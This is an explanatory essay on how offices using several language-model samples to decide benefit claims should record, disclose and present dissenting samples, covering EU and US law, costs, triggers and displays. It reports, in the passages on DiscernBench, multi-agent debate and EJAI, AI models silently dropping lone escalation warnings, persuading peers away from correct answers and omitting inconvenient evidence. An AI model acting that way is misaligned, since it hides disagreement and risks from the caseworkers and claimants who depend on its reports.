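People disagree about whether this kind of arbitrariness wrongs anyone. Cooper and colleagues consider it intuitively unfair and a threat to the legitimacy of automated decisions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a dissertation that includes this research, also examines arbitrariness that comes from human decisions. That is one reason to doubt the complaint, since claimants have always depended partly on which caseworker picked up the file. Another is that chance arguably matters only because it causes errors. If the claimant meets the benefit's eligibility rule, the refusal wronged her and would have done so even if the vote had been unanimous. If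 she doesn't meet it, she has lost nothing she was entitled to, however many samples would have paid her.

The argument is weaker where the rule is vague. If "reliably" has two reasonable meanings, there may be no fact about who is entitled, and the office owes two people with identical files at least the same answer. The office may also owe a claimant a decision based on reasons, because deciding by coin toss would treat her badly even if the result happened to be right.

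The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), argue that an arbitrary decision is not usually wrong in itself. They are more concerned that when many institutions rely on the same system, it can shut the same people out everywhere for no good reason. Voting across several runs of a model removes most of the luck of a single run, but the outcome still depends just as much on which model the office happened to choose. If every benefits office in the country uses that model, everyone in the same position loses.

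### What the law requires now

None of the European or American rules described here requires an office to record or disclose minority reasoning, though some require logs or explanations that could include it.

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes access to essential services and the administration of justice. Draft guidelines would treat several AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision as one system, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, a review by a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. A panel of three models would therefore count as a single high-risk system, even if a caseworker approved every refusal. Four articles matter most for a stored dissent:

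- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows, it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A split vote could be a relevant event for a benefits system, but the article doesn't settle this.
- Article 14 requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to overreliance and override it. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* leaves open whether they need to see a contrary argument to do so.
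- Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.
- Article 86 gives a person whom such a decision seriously affects a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it must cover the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A 14-to-6 vote might be one of those elements, but the article doesn't say so.

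The EU postponed most of these duties in July 2026. Under the amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Articles 12, 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. If a public authority's system is already in use by then, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless the system's design changes significantly first. It is unclear whether a claimant can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, and the amendments didn't change the article's text. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

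The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In the leading case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet, as CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a list of every step would not be enough, according to Mondaq. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

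Twenty raw samples would probably not be concise and intelligible enough. But an office that counts votes does "actually apply" voting, so an honest account of its procedure would arguably have to mention the vote and perhaps its result. The ruling concerned a credit score and did not address this point.

Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions, while Article 86 also covers AI that assists a person. The caseworker's approval might therefore take the disability claim outside the GDPR right. But it might not if she merely signs what the system produces, because in 2023 the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender relied on it heavily. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues its practical effect may be limited. Separate changes to the GDPR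 were still before the European Parliament in August 2026, according to Kowalski.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments. The person who decides must state the reasons and indicate the evidence, but need not write a full opinion or give any account of the reasoning that lost. The requirement to state reasons and evidence would help a claimant whose letter ignored the physiotherapist, although the ruling concerned people who were already receiving payments, not new applicants.

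### An explanation that she can use

The Court of Justice has said that the GDPR right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, and *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues for the same standard under Article 86. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that neither regulation explains why contesting a decision is valuable. The reason affects how much of the dissent the claimant should receive.

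If the purpose of storing the dissent is to correct errors, she needs the argument about reliable walking and the page of the letter that supports it. Whether that argument reflects how the system actually reasoned hardly matters, because the tribunal can check it against the file. If the purpose is to respect her as someone entitled to understand and answer a decision about her life, a plausible argument may not be enough. She could reasonably want a true account of how the office decided, including that the system was divided.

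Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a relational approach may best protect the ability to contest decisions. This approach treats litigants as social beings and focuses on whether the right works in practice. By that standard, sending the complete record to a woman in constant pain who has no lawyer would achieve little. It would be more useful to send her a short statement of the strongest losing argument and make the full samples available to her adviser.

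### Appeals, privacy and coaching

Disclosure could lead to many failed appeals. If all 240 claimants with an unprompted dissent in the invented office appealed, 60 would deserve to win and 180 to lose. More appeals would fail if a single contrary sample counted as a dissent, because even a very accurate set of 20 samples often includes one. Tribunals could limit such appeals by refusing to treat a split vote as a ground of appeal in itself, so that claimants had to rely on the dissenting argument. The 180 failed appeals would still take up time that other claimants need, and the office would have to weigh that against the 60 people who should have received the benefit.

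Twenty samples also contain more about the claimant than her refusal letter does. Each may repeat her medical history, and some may add guesses, for instance that she is depressed or exaggerates her pain. Six months of storage may be too short for an appeal and is too short for an audit covering several years, but data protection law forbids the office to keep personal data for longer than it needs. An auditor who wants to check whether splits cluster by ethnicity also needs to know people's ethnicity. The 2026 amendments on EUR-Lex allow organisations to use such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

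Coaching is a danger mainly if advisers can collect many records, because they could then work out which phrases make the model more likely to grant a claim and put them in every application. Some of this would be harmless or even good. A claimant who learns that the rule is about reliable walking can describe her condition in terms that matter, just as lawyers use published judgments to prepare a case. Coaching becomes a problem when wording changes the verdict but the facts are the same. People with advisers would then do better than people without, and the votes would be a less useful warning, since a well-coached false claim might win all 20 votes. Showing each claimant only her own record would make such phrases harder to find.

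### The incentive to sample once

An office can avoid all this by running the model once per claim. No file would then contain a dissent, whereas a vote among 20 samples would leave one in nearly every file like the disability claimant's. Sampling once would make the office's records look cleaner, but the office would treat people with identical files far less equally than if it used the vote.

Setting the model's randomness to zero would hide the problem differently. Repeated runs would nearly always agree, but a small change in the file's wording might still reverse the answer. An office could also hide it by letting several agents discuss each claim and storing only the final vote.

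A law that required offices to keep whatever dissent they produced would reward all these choices. Offices would find it harder to avoid a duty to keep what a reviewer needs to repeat the decision: the file exactly as the model received it, the instruction, the settings and the model version. A tribunal could then draw 20 samples of its own, even if the office had drawn only one. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version available, and an appeal may come a year or more after the refusal. If the old version is gone, samples from a newer model could still supply the argument about reliable walking, but they would not show how divided the original system would have been.

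## Which decisions should carry a minority record, and what should it contain?

Keeping the file, the instruction and the model version would let a tribunal repeat a decision. But an office that draws 20 samples per claim still has to decide what to do with the samples that disagree with the verdict. It could store none of them, store them all without showing them to caseworkers, show caseworkers all of them, or show only some.

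### Four policies and what they cost

Keeping no record of minority reasoning makes sense for minor decisions that are easy to reverse, such as which team should open a letter. If the verdict is wrong, someone forwards the letter, and nobody would have read the dissent anyway. Discarding the dissent makes much less sense for a disability claim, because the claimant and the tribunal could lose access to the argument about whether the claimant can walk reliably. Some offices will also have a legal duty to keep logs.

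If an office stores every sample but shows caseworkers none, the dissents don't affect their decisions. They can't confuse caseworkers or help them catch a mistake before the letter goes out. Only people who appeal and auditors who later study the office's work can benefit from them.

Showing every dissent could prevent more wrongful refusals, but reading them takes a lot of time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and a caseworker needs four minutes to read a dissent. Even if each sample were right 90% of the time, 20 samples would include at least one dissent on 88% of files, so the office should plan for one on nearly every file. Reading one dissent per file would take about 6,700 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs. If the office showed dissents only on the 8% of files with a large minority, say at least five of the 20 samples, reading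 them would take about 530 hours, or a third of one job.

| Policy | Reading time a year | Who can use the dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | None | Nobody |
| Store everything, show nothing | None | Tribunals, auditors and any claimants who receive the record |
| Show every dissent | 6,700 hours | The same people, and caseworkers on every file |
| Show only large minorities | 530 hours | The same people, and caseworkers on 8% of files |

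Storage costs hardly affect the choice. Twenty one-page samples for each of 100,000 decisions make two million pages, which would fit on a memory stick at about three kilobytes a page. Drawing the samples costs far more. If each one cost 5p (also an invented figure), drawing 20 per file would cost £100,000 a year, compared with £5,000 for one per file. Reading the dissents on 8% of files would cost about £13,000 at £25 an hour. An office that already takes a vote therefore gets its dissents almost free, while an office that now samples once would spend about seven times as much on the extra samples as on reading the dissents.

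The benefits office could save money by drawing more samples only on difficult files. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a method of this kind, which cut false alarms by 40% compared with a single run but did not reduce the number of real risks missed. Stopping early can also hide a dissent. If the office stopped whenever the first five samples agreed, a claim like the disability claimant's would look unanimous about 17% of the time.

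### A narrow margin

The simplest way to choose which files carry a minority record is by the vote margin. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that gave no answer when the most common answer fell short of a set share of the votes. On arithmetic problems and questions about clinical notes, this made the remaining answers much more trustworthy, with a relatively small drop in the number of questions answered. An office could pass the unanswered files to caseworkers.

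*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of AI agents on yes-or-no questions about Japan's Civil Code, such as whether a guardian can cancel an adult ward's purchase of daily necessities. The agents had different expert personas, discussed each question and then voted. With mid-tier models, the agents split on about 25% of the questions, and the system was right on only 48% of those, which is no better than guessing. When the vote was unanimous, it was right about 70% of the time.

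At those rates, 1,000 questions would produce 250 split votes with 130 mistakes, and 750 unanimous votes with 225 mistakes. Even if people answered every split question correctly, nearly two thirds of the mistakes would remain. The 30% error rate on unanimous votes is far too high to justify Nguyen and colleagues' suggestion of sending split votes to human experts while "confidently automating unanimous cases".

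Stronger models should do better, since the best combination of model and method in the study was right about 90% of the time overall. But the system consistently got some 17% to 24% of the questions wrong. Most of these required legal knowledge missing from the supplied text, so the agents agreed on the same wrong answer without useful debate. An office should therefore recheck a random selection of unanimous files before automating the rest. Rechecking 1,000 files at half an hour each would take 500 hours, about as long as reading the large minorities, and would measure a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

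A better trigger reduces the work but may not reduce it to 8% of files. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) studied how many cases clinicians had to review when a model judged whether patients had moved to a new line of treatment. To bring the remaining error down to 5%, they had to review 82% of cases if they chose them at random, 62% if they started with those where the model reported the least confidence, and 45% if they used the study's selection method. Perfect selection would still have required 30%. An office has to choose its margin by the error it can accept, and then check whether it has enough staff for the reviews.

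### Severe harm alleged by one sample

When a missed danger could kill someone, the decision should carry a minority record even if the minority is small. If one sample out of 20 flags a medical referral as possible cancer, a doctor should probably see that sample. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system of AI agents for healthcare safety with a similar rule, in which a flag from any one agent can send the case to the next tier.

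Breast screening in Norway gives some idea of how informative a lone warning is. Two readers interpret each mammogram independently before a consensus step. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports on 487,118 mammograms. In 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one reader had marked the image as suspicious. About 8% of the women called back after such a split had cancer, compared with 21% when both readers were suspicious. The lone warnings were weaker evidence, but ignoring them would have missed 697 cancers. Neither reader had seen anything suspicious in 81% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, although some of those may not have been visible at the time.

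*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off in such caution. Two statistical models (not language models) rated the severity of 82,332 records of computer network traffic. When the two disagreed, the system took the more severe rating, and it sent some uncertain "normal" ratings to an analyst. Compared with averaging the two models, this cut the share of records rated too low from 4.8% to 1.7%, assuming the analysts made no mistakes. But the share rated exactly right fell from 80.8% to 73.6% because many more records were rated too high, with about three extra false alarms for each danger the system no longer underrated. Of the records still rated too low after the rule for disagreements was applied, 90.6% were ones on which the two models had agreed.

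With 20 samples, false alarms add up quickly. Suppose each sample flags severe harm in 1% of harmless files. At least one of the 20 would flag 18% of those files, but two or more would flag fewer than 2%. If the harm is real and each sample has a 30% chance of detecting it, requiring two samples instead of one makes little difference, because at least two will detect it 99% of the time. But if each has only a 5% chance, at least one will detect it 64% of the time and at least two only 26%. One sample should therefore be enough for the most severe harms, and the office should require two or three for the rest.

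The office should also write the trigger into ordinary software rather than leave it to a model that combines the answers. In *DiscernBench* (2026), specialist agents advised a final model whether to cooperate, refuse or escalate. One final model followed a lone recommendation to escalate 69.8% of the time and a lone recommendation to cooperate 0.2% of the time. Another, Llama-3.2-3B, never followed a lone recommendation to escalate. Nobody had chosen either rule, and an office could use such a model for years without knowing which warnings it discards.

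### Evidence the majority ignored

Two files with the same vote can deserve different treatment, depending on why the minority disagreed. The minority may have weighed the same documents differently from the majority, or it may have found a letter that the majority never mentioned.

*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether such differences help predict mistakes. Five agents answered 2,750 questions, and when they disagreed, a model read all five arguments and scored the disagreement. The scores covered, among other things, how far the two sides cited the same evidence, how much the minority added, how strong its argument was and where the reasoning diverged. A simple statistical model then combined the scores with the vote to estimate how likely the majority was to be right.

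When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one, this estimate was higher for the right verdict about 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the vote alone. On the yes-or-no questions, which are closest to a benefit claim, the figures were 71% and 65%. Jiang concludes that a majority is less reliable when the minority makes a strong argument from new evidence, even if the margin is the same. The experiment supports this trigger only indirectly, because on the yes-or-no questions the most useful score apart from the vote was how certain the majority sounded.

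The method needs one extra model call for each split vote. An office could reduce this extra computation by requiring every sample to list the pages it relies on, so that ordinary software can find the pages that only the minority cites. In the disability claim, the software would flag the physiotherapist's letter if none of the 14 refusals cited it.

### Files with no dissent

None of these triggers works on a unanimous file unless the office looks for an objection. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) looked for objections with a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers to each question. On a standard set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed immediately on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

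The researchers had the system search for documents that contradicted its answer, then answer again using those documents. The system changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its right ones. They also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another, since samples that share a mistake may each contain a different justification for it. With both tests, the system could answer about 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9%, down from 13.4%, and refer the rest to a person. That is a lot of referrals for a modest gain, so an office might reserve these checks for decisions where a mistake would do serious harm.

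### What the record should contain

Twenty raw samples are too much for someone in a hurry to read, so the office should keep them for auditors and put a short summary on top. The table shows an example summary for the disability claim, with an invented majority answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Votes before any discussion | 14 refuse, 6 grant |
| Point of divergence | Whether walking 200 metres once shows that the claimant can do it reliably |
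| Evidence cited | For refusal: assessor's report. For granting: physiotherapist's letter, passage on lying down after a walk |
| Source of the dissent | Sampled, with no instruction to disagree |
| Majority's answer | Three samples argue that the letter describes a temporary flare-up. The other 11 do not address it |

The vote has to be taken before any discussion because agents can talk one another out of a correct answer. On one of the Civil Code questions, all three agents began with the right answer. One then raised a mistaken objection, the other two accepted it, and the final answer was wrong.

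Recording where the minority's reasoning diverged from the majority's shows the reader which steps to check. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that compares several chains of reasoning and examines the points where they diverge. In one example, this exposed a mix-up of units and an unsupported assumption about a population in the majority's reasoning, and the method recovered the minority's correct answer. The method can do little when all the chains are nearly identical or none of them is right.

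A required format with exact citations works much better than free text for recording the evidence. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had a model audit 100 records of AI agents working together in simulated companies. When the model had to fill in a fixed report and cite the relevant steps, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that led to a real step in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote freely. A working citation doesn't prove that the cited step supports the finding, so the researchers checked that separately.

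Fixed fields can distort a record too. In one of the simulated companies, agents passed along information about a discount that nobody had approved, and 38 of 150 final emails to customers misstated the request's status. The approval status most often first went wrong in a status field in the customer database. A field that allowed only "dissent resolved" or "dissent unresolved" could similarly distort the argument about reliable walking, so each entry should link to the original wording. Ma and colleagues list the suppression of an expert minority as a separate risk, but they did not test it.

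One of Jiang's five agents was told to act as a devil's advocate and look for reasons the obvious answer might be wrong, so its dissents were partly a result of those instructions. An office that gives its agents roles should record each role beside the vote. Otherwise, a caseworker may not realize that a dissenting agent had been told to look for objections.

The majority's answer to the objection should come from the majority's own samples. If none of them addresses it, the field should state that. A model could easily write a convincing reply after the vote, but that reply would have played no part in the verdict and could reassure the caseworker without good reason. If the office wants a reply, it could show the model the dissent, draw new samples, and record how many still refuse the claim and why, labeling them as drawn after the vote.

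### Three ways to show a split

Once a file reaches a caseworker, the office has to choose how to present the vote. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing three displays. In the disability claim, they might look like this:

- Individual verdicts. The caseworker sees all 20 verdicts and has to work out for herself what a 14-to-6 split means.
- Verdicts with the vote margin and estimated confidence. The display adds that the margin is eight votes and that refusals with this margin have been right about 80% of the time.
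- An openly reconciled answer. The system recommends refusal, explains how it dealt with the disagreement, gives its estimated confidence and lets the caseworker open all 20 samples.

All three would also show how often a panel like this one should split even when it is working well. None has been tested with users. The researchers propose measuring how accurate users' judgements are, whether they rely on the system as much as the vote justifies, and how hard they find it to reconcile the verdicts.

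The first display requires no estimate that could be wrong, but it leaves the most work to the caseworker. The second gives her a reason to doubt narrow votes more than wide ones, though the office can calculate the 80% only if it has enough past claims with known outcomes. The third is the quickest to read, but it depends most on the model that writes the reconciled answer, and that model may weaken the dissent. The option to open the samples may not help much, because people in other experiments rarely opened sources or asked for second opinions. As a safeguard, Sasahara and colleagues also keep a minority's warning of serious risk visible when the system presents a reconciled answer.

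Until someone runs the comparison, the second display seems the best to try first, with the short record underneath it. A caseworker would then see how much doubt the vote justifies and which document could settle the matter.

### When the rule is unclear

Samples may also disagree because the rule has more than one reasonable meaning, in which case the verdict isn't simply right or wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that this is common when people and models classify political texts. The three authors and 13 language models applied the same written instructions to texts from 14 published studies. The models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts where the three authors disagreed as on texts where the authors agreed.

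For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with people, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

If the benefits office finds that many of its splits come from different readings of "reliably", someone with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide whether the word means, for example, "on most days" or "twice in one day". Drawing more samples or showing more dissents won't settle that question, but that person could use the stored dissents to see which cases the rule needs to cover.

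### Questions without a correct answer

Choosing between those two meanings partly means deciding whom the benefit is for, and reasonable people who accept the same facts can disagree about that. A majority of samples can't establish the right answer to such a question. If 14 samples use the stricter meaning, that shows how this model tends to answer, which may reflect its training or the wording of the instruction.

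The vote also doesn't show what share of people would agree. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how people would divide over whether a post was hate speech, what emotion it expressed, or which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. They compared models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as maths, with models trained mainly on human feedback. On the items that divided people most, the models trained on checkable answers predicted the split better in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons.

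Asking the other models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions, so reasoning itself did not cause the problem. The researchers suggest that training on single correct answers makes a model worse at recognising when several answers are defensible. In the 40 examples they read, the models trained this way mostly treated the written guidelines as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the others took people's different backgrounds into account.

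Counting a model's repeated answers also worked badly. On the most divisive items, asking the model directly what share of people would choose an answer did better in 98% of comparisons. In many of the tests, small models trained on thousands of real human judgements predicted the division better than large ones. The large models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an office that wants to know how the public divides should ask the public.

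A record of a dispute about values therefore needs a different form. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built a system for residents judging whether their county should accept a data centre. Two AI personas, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, receive the same evidence and argue from opposing priorities, and the second responds to the first. The system then lists the core issue, the evidence both personas share, how each interprets it, and what information is missing. It does not take a vote or look for a compromise.

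In a technical test, the corporate persona left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. Alone, it covered 23 of the 27 points it should have addressed, but exchanges between the two personas covered 26 or 27. Fifteen people then used the system to prepare for an imaginary town hall meeting. The researchers counted 21 times that people checked a claim, compared with 12 when they used an ordinary chatbot with the same documents. The study is too small to prove that the personas caused the difference, and the system had other features the chatbot lacked.

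Some participants disliked the personas. One called them "stock character[s]", and another wanted to hear from a neutral resident. Participants also drew on local testimony less often with this system than with the chatbot or a plain map. Two opposed advocates can make a dispute seem to have exactly two sides of equal weight, when the people who would live beside the data centre may want something else, such as a limit on its water use. Both personas argue positions they were assigned, so their disagreement isn't evidence of how residents feel.

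A record of this kind on the meaning of "reliably" would set out each reading, the facts both sides accept, who would gain or lose the benefit under each reading, and which official or elected body has the authority to choose. It would leave out the 14-to-6 vote. The office's staff would also have to decide which questions belong in this kind of record. Sasahara and colleagues argue that an AI system should not make that decision alone, because if it treats a contested issue as settled, it can hide the disagreement from all its users.
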